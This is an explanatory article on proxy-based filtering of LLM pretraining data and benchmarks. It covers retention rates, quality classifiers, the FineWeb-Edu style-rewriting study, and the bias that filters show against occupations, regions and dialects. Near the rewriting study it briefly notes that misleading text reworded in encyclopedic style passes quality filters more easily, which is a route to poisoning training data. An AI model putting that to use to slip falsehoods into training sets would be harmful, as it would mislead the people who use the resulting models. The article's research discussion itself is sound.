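# Filtering training data and benchmarks by proxy, and the capabilities this leaves out

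## How training text and test questions are selected

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its developers never use all the text they can get. They select it with automatic rules, since nobody can read billions of web pages, and they also select the questions on which they test the finished model. Such a rule uses something easy to measure, such as the share of lines that end in a punctuation mark, in place of something hard to judge, such as whether a page is worth learning from. The easily measured property is the proxy, and the property developers care about is the target. When the two differ, a rule can throw away good material. If the mismatch is worse for some kinds of text than for others, whole dialects, subjects or skills can become scarce even though nobody decided to remove them.

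### Pretraining and Common Crawl

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Success is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over a text. A lower loss is better. A model that guesses blindly among roughly 50,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained a model with one billion parameters on raw web text and reached a loss of 3.37, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 3% for the right token. Later stages teach a model to follow instructions or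 to reason step by step, but most of the computing comes before them. In *Olmo 3*, a report on an open family of models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) put the base model's share of all computing at over 90%.

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007 (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). The August 2026 snapshot, collected over two weeks, contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content (Common Crawl, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, combined all the snapshots from before 2023 into DCLM-Pool, which has 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. A pool is the full collection from which a selection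 is made.

### From web page to training set

*FLUX* (2026), which presents a new way of preparing Common Crawl text, describes existing pipelines as largely alike in their core design. Pipelines for other languages use the same steps; *MoganBert-TR* (2026), for example, applies them to Turkish with small changes. As a result, a page that fails in one pipeline is likely to fail in others.

The first step is extracting text from web pages. Common Crawl publishes both the raw HTML pages and a ready-made plain-text version. Penedo and colleagues found too many menus and too much boilerplate in the plain text, so they extracted their own from the raw pages. Li and colleagues compared models trained on text extracted in different ways, averaging their scores over 22 test tasks on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score. Models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and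 models trained on the output of two better extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5.

The next step is language identification, in which a small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English.

Developers next apply hand-written rules about the surface of the text. The rules for C4, an early web dataset still in use, drop every line that lacks a final punctuation mark and every page that contains a curly bracket, a character typical of program code. When Penedo and colleagues tested these rules one at a time, the punctuation rule gave the largest improvement on a common test, but it also removed around 30% of all tokens, which they thought was too much. To find rules that removed less text, they compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics and looked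 for values that were more common in the worse one. This gave 16 candidate rules, and they chose three after training a small model on the output of each. One of the three drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and removes only about 10% of tokens. Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about one percent.

The punctuation rule rests only on a correlation in that snapshot, where pages with little punctuation tended to be worse. A useful poem or parts list may still fail it. Ettinger and colleagues, cleaning a collection of academic PDFs, dropped documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and a sound statistical yearbook could exceed both limits.

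Deduplication removes repeated text, and developers disagree about how much of it to do and when. The last step is usually to score pages for quality. A trained classifier measures how closely each page resembles a reference set, a small collection of text that the developers consider good, and the pipeline keeps the closest matches. Li and colleagues kept the top 10%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, their best classifier raised the average score across 22 tasks from 27.5 to 30.2.

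### How much each filter keeps

A filter keeps or discards documents according to a proxy and a threshold, and its retention rate is the share of the pool it keeps. Mohri and colleagues ran five common ones on the same random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, so the filters' retention rates are comparable.

| Filter | What it does | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Requires a minimum classifier score for English | 28.2% |
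| Repetition | Drops pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or word sequences | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Requires at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "and" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Combines the English, repetition and stop-word filters with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

The figures for the English, repetition and stop-word filters come from applying each one separately to the whole sample, whereas the figures for RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline describe complete pipelines, each named after the dataset it reproduces. If the three filters removed pages independently, applying all of them would leave 28.2% × 45.3% × 50.4%, or about 6.4%. RefinedWeb applies all three and more, yet keeps 13%. Pages that fail one rule therefore tend to fail the others as well, as expected when the stop words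 on the list are English. RefinedWeb's rules other than the English filter still discard more than half of what that filter lets through.

The share of text kept after filtering depends on the pool and on whether tokens or documents are counted. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of its pool, compared with 2.1% in the small sample. Part of the difference is probably due to duplicates, which become more frequent as a pool grows. Ettinger and colleagues, who count documents, started with 252.6 billion. They had 38.8 billion left after applying rules and language identification, and 9.7 billion after deduplication, just under 4% of the original number. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes another English web dataset, reports that 1.48% was kept, and that deduplication alone removed 90.2% of what reached that step.

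A low retention rate is not evidence that a filter works or that it does harm. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a small model whose data preparation kept 2.96 million of 9.65 million records. Its developers trained no comparison model without the filters, so they don't credit any of the filters with raising test scores. Besides the amount of data kept, coverage matters, which is the range of topics, language varieties, formats, skills and viewpoints that remains after selection. A pipeline could lose a dialect entirely while keeping 90% of the web, and one that keeps only 2% could still retain some of everything.

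### Deduplication, decontamination and reweighting

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) breaks every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to set how many times the document appears in the training set. In filtering, a document appears once or not at all, depending on its properties.

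Deduplication also sets counts to 0, but it removes a page because the dataset contains another copy. Penedo and colleagues break each document into overlapping runs of five words and compute 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. They treat two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. When two documents have a share *s* of their five-word runs in common, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% at *s* = 0.5 and about 77% at *s* = 0.75. Deduplication keeps one copy, so in principle no content is lost.

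Deduplication can act as a filter. Penedo and colleagues first removed every page from older snapshots that had a near-copy in a newer one. This left about a tenth of the 2013 snapshot, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the removed pages. The remaining pages contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists, apparently because people had kept the better pages online, where newer snapshots captured them again. Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each snapshot separately.

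Decontamination removes test questions from the training text, even when that text is excellent, so that a model cannot score well by having seen the answers. Li and colleagues looked for pages that contained a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, together with at least one of its answer options. They removed the matching strings and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions had probably not inflated the original score.

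Reweighting changes how often a kind of text appears in training. Developers may raise the share of science pages, or add Wikipedia and program code to the web text. Giving a text a weight of zero is the same as filtering it out. Ettinger and colleagues give an example of a schedule that discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. A page in the middle of the ranking is kept but appears far less often than the top pages, a difference that retention rates don't measure.

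### How test questions get selected

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which developers use to measure and compare models. Like the web pages in training data, the items are selected from a larger pool, in this case everything people might want a model to do. This selection is less visible because no one can list the whole pool. Benchmark makers set admission criteria, such as requiring each question to have one answer that a machine can check, and they exclude tasks that fail these criteria, however much those tasks matter to users.

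Developers then select benchmarks too. They compare versions of a dataset by training small models on each, and many benchmarks are useless for this because small models' scores are close to chance or vary erratically. Penedo and colleagues therefore chose tests on which scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance. Li and colleagues ran 53 tasks but based their main average on the 22 that gave a stable signal at small scale. Ettinger and colleagues removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after finding that models mostly switched between answering "yes" to every question and "no" to every question. They also excluded CruxEval, which tests whether models can predict the inputs and outputs of code, from the average that guided their decisions because they considered its score too noisy, although they thought the ability was relevant and unique.

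These are good reasons, since a test that cannot distinguish two datasets does not help in choosing between them. But stability at small scale is itself a proxy for whether a test is informative about the final model. An ability that shows only in large models, or only in noisy scores, has less influence on what the training set contains.

### Systematic exclusion

Every filter removes things, so removal alone cannot be the complaint. Suppose a filter gives document *x* a score *q(x)* and keeps it when the score is at least *t*. The filter systematically excludes a group *g* if

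P(*q(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is valuable, *x* in *g*) < P(*q(x)* ≥ *t* | *x* is valuable, *x* not in *g*).

That is, valuable documents in *g* are less likely to pass the filter than other valuable documents. The definition compares only valuable documents because a filter can keep different shares of two sources without excluding either. If two websites have 1,000 pages each, with 500 valuable pages on the first and 100 on the second, a filter that keeps 80% of the valuable pages on each site and nothing else will keep 40% of the first site and 8% of the second, but it excludes neither under this definition.

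The value of a page depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. If the developer wants a model of English only, a French cookery page has no value, and an English filter works as intended. But if the model is meant to know how people cook, the page is valuable, and the same filter systematically excludes French text.

The definition does not apply to spam. A good filter removes nearly all of it, but spam includes no valuable text whose chances of selection could be lower.

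A filter might discard a sound guide to repairing a washing machine because it is written in dialect and a language classifier scores it only 0.6 for English. The guide would have been useful both for its correct instructions and as an example of the dialect. One lost guide is little evidence of systematic exclusion, since filters make mistakes with every kind of text. To show systematic exclusion, someone has to collect sound guides in both the dialect and the standard language and compare how many of each the filter keeps. If it keeps 30 in 100 of the dialect guides and 70 in 100 of the standard ones, it excludes the dialect. The guides must be judged sound without using the filter's own score, so the definition is easy to state but laborious to apply.

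The opposite error is to keep a well-written article that is wrong. Such an article scores high but is not valuable, so it falls outside the definition, though keeping it may be the more harmful failure. Mohri and colleagues suspect that large models cope well with gibberish but poorly with fluent falsehood, such as many pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France. They looked for such text in Common Crawl by matching keywords from MMLU questions and having a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one in all four subjects they report. This is reassuring, but they call the study very brief, and it relies on a single model's judgement. Raising *t* is a poor remedy for such articles if the score responds mainly to style, because a wrong article then scores as well as a correct one,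 and the higher threshold removes the repair guide in dialect first.

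## What a quality score measures

Whether a filter responds mainly to style depends on how its developers compute the score. They can write rules by hand, measure how predictable a page is, train a classifier to recognise text they like, or copy the ratings of a large language model.

### Rules and perplexity

Hand-written rules are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can see what they measure. Besides the punctuation rule, Penedo and colleagues adopted one that drops a page when at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, and another that drops it when at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The duplicate-line rule removed 12.5% of tokens and the short-line rule 3.7%. Song lyrics will often fail both, because they tend to have short, repeated lines.

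Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.37 corresponds to a perplexity of about 29, as if the model were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens at each step. Developers use perplexity as a quality score by training a small model on text they trust and keeping the web pages it predicts well, giving them low perplexity. CC-100, an older web dataset, used a simple model of word sequences trained on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues used a 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers. Keeping the low-perplexity pages raised their average test score by 1.5 points, a little over half the gain from their best classifier.

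A page has low perplexity when a model trained on encyclopedias and papers can predict its text well. Gibberish raises perplexity, but so do dialect, unfamiliar names and new information, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these from gibberish.

### Classifiers trained on a reference set

OpenAI used a classifier to select web text for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes it as a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a page's word features into a number between 0 and 1. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvote points. The negative examples were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. Nobody judged the pages one by one, so the classifier learned to tell which collection a text came from. This is a fairly easy task.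 A reconstruction of the classifier in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) was 91.7% accurate on held-out text.

The GPT-3 filter used a random cut-off for each page. The software drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also some unlike the reference set. With the setting they chose, the probability of keeping a page with score *s* was (2 − *s*)⁻⁹, which is 100% for a score of 1, about 42% for 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large public training set, reports a similar filter with a less strict setting that kept 24% of pages, where the GPT-3 setting would have kept 6%. Its developers chose the setting to get the amount of text they needed.

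Li and colleagues dropped the lottery and simply kept the top 10%. They also changed the reference set. Theirs combined examples from OpenHermes, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants, with popular posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their classifier is fastText, a fast program that here looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on text selected with different reference sets, leaving the kind of classifier and the 10% cut-off unchanged:

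| Reference set | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, web pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2, pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The published RefinedWeb dataset, which uses no such quality classifier, scored 36.9 on the 22 tasks at the same scale. The comparison is loose because Li and colleagues filtered their own reproduction of RefinedWeb, but it suggests that a classifier with a poorly chosen reference set can be no better than no classifier. Although Wikipedia is carefully edited, selecting text that resembled it worked less well here than selecting text that resembled forum explanations and chatbot answers.

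### Ratings copied from a language model

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues selected from the 15 trillion in FineWeb, their general web dataset. They used Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, to rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, instead of collecting a reference set. Running a 70-billion-parameter model on the whole web would take too much computation, so they fitted a much smaller model to predict its ratings. An existing program converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and a linear regression converts the embedding into a score.

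They fitted the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and tested it on the remaining 50,000. With a cut-off of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines precision, the share of pages selected by the regression that Llama 3 had rated at least 3, and recall, the share of pages rated at least 3 that the regression selected. The test treats Llama 3's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal errors in them. The regression's score is a proxy for Llama 3's rating, which is a proxy for educational value, which is itself a proxy for value as training text.

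Penedo and colleagues told Llama 3 to rate pages partly on style and simplicity, adding one point at a time. A page gets the first point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula. The fourth requires that the page be suitable for grade school and show "a clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth requires that it be free of complex content. They aimed at school level so that Llama 3 wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. A sound graduate textbook can therefore get three points but shouldn't get five.

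Training on FineWeb-Edu, which was selected using this score, instead of FineWeb raised the results of models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens, from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Penedo and colleagues chose the cut-off of 3 based on benchmark results.

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset uses classifiers of the same design, built on the same embedding program. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, uses a different rubric that rates text for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. It suggests that an educational focus might favour exam-style text.

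### What an ideal classifier computes

For a classifier trained on a reference set, it is possible to work out exactly what a perfect version would measure. Let p_ref(*x*) be the density of documents like *x* in the reference set, meaning how common they are there, and let p_pool(*x*) be their density in the pool. Developers train the classifier on equal numbers of documents from both. Among all the training documents that look like *x*, the share that came from the reference set is then

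s(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / (p_ref(*x*) + p_pool(*x*)).

A perfect classifier outputs this share, since it is the correct probability that *x* came from the reference set. Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(*x*) gives

s(*x*) = r(*x*) / (r(*x*) + 1), where r(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / p_pool(*x*).

The score rises with the ratio *r*, so ranking documents by score gives the same order as ranking them by *r*. If the developers use unequal numbers of examples, this multiplies *r* by a constant, which changes the scores but not the order.

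Suppose document X has a density of 0.20 in both the reference set and the pool, so its ratio is 1 and its score is 0.50. Document Y has a density of 0.05 in the reference set and 0.01 in the pool, so its ratio is 5 and its score is 0.83. Documents like X are four times as common in the reference set as documents like Y, but the filter keeps Y first because documents like X are also common in the pool.

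A page's score therefore depends on what else is on the web. If websites published enough pages like Y to raise their density in the pool to 0.05, Y's score would fall to 0.50, even though Y itself had not changed. A kind of text that is missing from the reference set also has a ratio of zero, however good it is. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness, which affect the score only through the choice of reference set.

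Real classifiers estimate the ratio from limited features, so they can pick up accidental differences between the two collections. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the reference set was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and model-written answers, and the pool was RedPajama-V2, a large web dataset. The OpenOrca texts were shorter than the web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Restricting the OpenOrca examples by length didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also picked web pages of similar length as negative examples.

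### Filtered text and the reference set

A stricter filter may not yield text more like the reference set, as the example of X and Y suggests. A filter that accepts only ratios above 2 keeps Y and drops X entirely, so the model is trained on none of the kind of document that makes up a fifth of the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. They tried several reference sets, including OpenOrca, OpenHermes combined with "Explain Like I'm Five", KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web text), and a mathematics collection. For each set, they trained a classifier and kept different top-scoring fractions of RedPajama-V2, always leaving enough text that no model saw a page twice. They then measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, and loss on the reference set.

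Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was the mathematics collection, where accuracy fell when the filter kept too little, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised. As the filter tightened, loss on the reference set fell and then rose again for every reference set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

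The loss says something about the text itself. If a model reproduces the distribution of its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set equals

H(p_ref) + KL(p_ref ‖ p_kept).

H is the entropy of the reference set, which is the same for every filter. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A rising loss therefore means the kept text is becoming less like the reference set. This is approximate, because small models reproduce their training text only roughly.

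To see where the extra loss came from, Nait Saada and colleagues sorted KnowledgePile by its own classifier's scores and split it into ten equal parts. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set as well as the pool. This is because kept documents have the density they had in the pool, up to a constant, and p_pool equals p_ref / *r*. The filtered data is therefore equivalent to the reference set with documents below the cut-off removed and the rest weighted by 1/*r*.

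The part of KnowledgePile that this hidden selection keeps happens to suit the test, ARC-Easy. The top-scoring tenths are closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space, and further training on the top tenth improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score. Training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not improve it.

They also tried a method that is designed to imitate the reference set. It sorts documents into thousands of clusters and draws from each in proportion to its share of the reference set, so documents like X would keep their share. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the resulting models predicted it well but did worse on the test than models trained on filtered text. When ARC-Easy was both the reference set and the test, imitating the reference set well did lead to good test results.

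Another experiment tested whether a developer with an unlimited reference set should simply train on it. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool and treated this selection as a new reference set. They then trained a second classifier on it and kept only the top 1%. A model trained on that 1% reached an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. The result shows that a second, much stricter selection improved on a loose one. Because the reference set was itself the output of a filter, the result is weak evidence about how filtered web text compares with a hand-picked collection of the same size.

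### Filtering as noise removal

Nait Saada and colleagues think their results support filtering. The pool is noisy, so the reference documents that resemble it are probably the weaker ones, and the classifier helps by giving them low scores. In their view, filtering works by removing bad text on a large scale, and searching for a tiny subset of excellent text is a mistake. The classifier learns what to look for from a small reference set, and the large pool supplies the variety that set lacks.

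This explains why filters can work so well despite their crude definition of quality. But their success depends on common web text being mostly bad. The ratio is low for spam, which is rare in the reference set, but it is also modest for ordinary, competent pages of a kind common in both collections, like document X. The experiments don't separate these cases, because they measure the average effect on a test. Most of them used ARC-Easy and models far smaller than today's. In these experiments, no reference set was best on all tests, and different sets suited different benchmarks, with OpenOrca closer to MMLU and KnowledgePile closer to ARC-Easy.

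To ask whether the score measures quality in some more general sense, they proposed a property called data-conditioning. A dataset *A* is better conditioned than a dataset *B* if a model trained on *A* predicts *B* at least as well as a model trained on *B* itself:

L(model trained on *A*, tested on *B*) ≤ L(model trained on *B*, tested on *B*),

where L is the loss. With perfect training and unlimited data this would be impossible except as a tie, because nothing prepares a model for *B* better than *B*. In practice training is imperfect, and cleaner text may be so much easier to learn from that it wins even on dirty text.

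The researchers first tested the idea on artificial noise by scrambling the order of the tokens in a chosen share of web documents. Models trained on less scrambled data mostly did better on more scrambled data too, except those trained on wholly unscrambled text. This ordering roughly held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers found no such ordering when they repeated the test on text ranked by a classifier that used OpenOrca as its reference set. When they divided the pool into bands by score, models trained on middle bands predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. They suggest this may be because the middle bands are more diverse.

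The filter can still be useful despite this failure, since filtering with the same reference set had raised test accuracy. Good text also doesn't need to have the property. Excellent cookery pages, for example, may not help a model predict court judgments, even badly written ones. But the test does rule out treating the score as a single scale from dirty to clean, like the one produced by scrambling. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the score has more to do with similarity of style and subject, and that developers should see filtering only as a way to bring the training text closer to their evaluations.

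### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

If style affects a page's quality score, changing the style while keeping the content should change the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* on 100,000 random documents from FineWeb. They instructed a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article, keep all the facts, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. Then they scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

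| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, "Mixtral" | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, "Nemotron" | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts documents that scored 2 or less before the rewrite. For FineWeb-Edu, the abstract gives about 7% instead of 6%. The filter normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so rewriting everything would probably enlarge the selection by more than half, although the 9% is a share of tokens and the 6% or 7% is a share of documents.

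A chatty note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips scored 0.52. The same note scored 2.76 under the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and with "I" replaced by "the user". Penedo and colleagues round scores to whole numbers before applying their threshold of 3, so the rewritten note would have entered FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting raised the score of a blog post inviting readers to answer a haiku from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a classroom exercise on binary code, which was already educational, barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

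Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also drew 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject domains and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rewritten versions scored higher on average than the originals in every domain. The effect was strong in books and literature, where about three quarters of the rewritten documents scored near or above the median of the originals. Scores also differed between domains before any rewriting, with science among the highest. Penedo and colleagues had found a similar skew in FineWeb-Edu, which has more on education and history than FineWeb and less on business, entertainment and travel. An educational score can favor science without being wrong, but that preference is a problem for a developer whose users ask about other subjects.

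The experiment nearly isolates style, but the rewriting model sometimes added content. Its version of the binary-code exercise, for instance, ends with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that such noise makes their figures approximate, but the consistent rise in scores across three classifiers and 26 domains is harder to attribute to stray additions. The rise implies that a classifier can score two pages with nearly the same facts differently because one is informal and personal and the other reads like an encyclopedia. It also implies that anyone who wants to get poor or misleading text into a training set can easily improve its chances by rewriting it in an encyclopedic style.

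The study didn't train a language model on the rewritten text, so it doesn't show that the misjudged pages would do harm. They might even help, since other developers rewrite weak web text in Wikipedia style to make it better training material. If an orderly presentation makes facts easier to learn, the rewritten tea note's higher score may be correct about its value for training, even though it is wrong about its educational value. Settling this would require training matched models on the original and rewritten versions of the same pages, then testing them on informal language as well as facts.

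### Human ratings

Errors in the small classifiers' scores could come from the classifiers themselves or from the large model's ratings they were trained on. To check the ratings, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three master's students score each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as the large model, Llama 3.1 70B. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. This suggests that the model's ratings are too generous and that the classifiers therefore also score too high.

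However, the 100 documents were far from typical. The researchers picked them from those whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced them so that each language model rating was equally common. Most ratings on the web are low, so the gap there could be quite different. An average gap also doesn't show whether the ranking is wrong. If people rated every page exactly 0.77 points lower, the pages would stay in the same order, and a developer could correct for the difference by raising the threshold.

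It is also unclear whether a filter should agree with people. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether web documents would be useful for training a language model. Three people judged each of the 499 documents, and pairs of judges agreed 71% of the time on average. The researchers then measured how often various filters ranked a random document that the majority had judged useful above a random one that the majority had not. A filter that asks a language model whether a page is helpful did this about 82% of the time, and a model trained on the pages it selected had an average test score of about 28.5. The best and worst fastText classifiers both did it about 73% of the time, yet several fastText classifiers led to scores above 31.

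The link between agreement with people and model performance was weak on individual tests. It was slightly positive for StrategyQA, which tests multi-step reasoning, and negative for SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. Li and colleagues suspect that people choosing pages by hand would choose too uniform a collection, but they did not test this.

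## Whose language, knowledge and values are filtered out

People write differently depending on where they grew up, what work they do and what they believe, so a filter that responds to style or subject can remove more of one group's text than another's. Researchers test for this by running a filter on text whose origin they know or can estimate, and comparing how much of each kind it keeps. A filter excludes speakers if it gives low scores to a dialect, or to writing from poor districts, whatever the subject. It excludes topics if it scores home repair below politics, whoever the writer is. It excludes viewpoints if it gives different scores to two texts on the same topic, in the same kind of English, because of the opinions in them. There is plenty of evidence on topics, mixed evidence on speakers and little evidence on viewpoints.

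### Topics and trades

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* applies its reconstruction of the GPT-3 filter to 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers published between 2010 and 2019. The researchers fitted a regression to the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. On a scale from 0 to 100, compared with pieces about food, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5.

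They also compared the filter's quality scores with three human standards. The first was factual reliability. Scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate highly did not differ significantly from those for 7,700 articles from outlets with low ratings. The second was the grades on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for foreign learners. The correlation between grade and quality score was only 0.12. The essay question mattered far more, and essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points above those on the baseline question. The third was the Pulitzer Prize. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning novels and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

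These comparisons show that a high score from this filter is not a sign of accuracy or literary merit. This is unsurprising, because the classifier counts words, which is a poor way to check facts, and GPT-3's developers were not trying to select prize-winning poetry.

School newspapers are a narrow kind of text. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the wider web using 10.3 million websites that have a page about their owner. They inferred each owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters on another page picked at random from the same site. For the nine filters that give a score, they simulated a strict rule that keeps about the top tenth of pages and a lenient one that removes about the bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, the strict rule would keep about 10% of each occupation's pages and the lenient rule would remove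 about 10%.

| Reference set or purpose of the filter | High rate of keeping under the strict rule | High rate of removal under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | News correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
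| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |
| Recognising English (fastText) | People who describe themselves as Christian, 32% | Lighting designers, 19% |

The first four rows result from how a reference set determines the score. Reddit users link to a lot of writing about software, and Wikipedia has many articles on composers and scientists but few on planning a wedding. In occupations that a filter already scored highly, pages with more of the occupation's own words tended to score even higher. In the lowest-scoring occupations, those words either didn't raise the score or lowered it further. So the model may lose home inspectors' knowledge along with their advertisements.

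Some of these removals are easy to defend. The tenth filter, a set of hand-written rules from an earlier language model called Gopher, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the kinds of site that filters often removed. They found lists of product names and specifications, probably from pages that had relied on pictures. Such pages may contain little useful text once software has stripped out the pictures.

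The filters didn't consistently favour powerful groups either. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can pay for editing. Almost every filter still removed a larger share of organisations' pages when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The filters did remove more pages from low-prestige occupations, as expected, but the effect was small.

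### Class, region and language

To compare school newspapers from different places, the researchers matched 968 schools to census data and estimated how each feature of a district related to its newspaper's average score. The estimated score was about 7 points higher for an entirely urban county than for an entirely rural one. Each doubling of home values was associated with an increase of 1 point, as was a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the measured features explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

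Under the GPT-3 selection rule, a seven-point difference in score makes the urban page in this example almost one and a half times as likely to enter the training set. A page with score *s* has a (2 − *s*)⁻⁹ chance of selection, which is 0.84% for a score of 0.30 and 1.23% for the urban page's score of 0.37.

However, nobody rated the articles' quality. Larger and richer schools may offer more teaching and editing, so part of the gap may reflect better writing. The results show whose text the filter would remove more often, but they don't establish systematic exclusion, because that requires comparing equally valuable documents.

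Errors are clearer in language identification, because whether a page is in English is a matter of fact. Lucy and colleagues tested four language identification programs that developers use. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since 29% of the East Asian sites belonged to a cluster about industrial equipment that scores badly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four programs after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

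The study found two reasons why the programs gave some English pages low scores. The programs mistook English paragraphs for another language when the paragraphs contained many names of local people, places or products. Other pages actually mixed languages, for example by giving the same text in English and Chinese, and the programs scored each page as a whole. The study probably understates the problem, because it included only pages that one of the four programs had rated as more likely English than not. A country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores.

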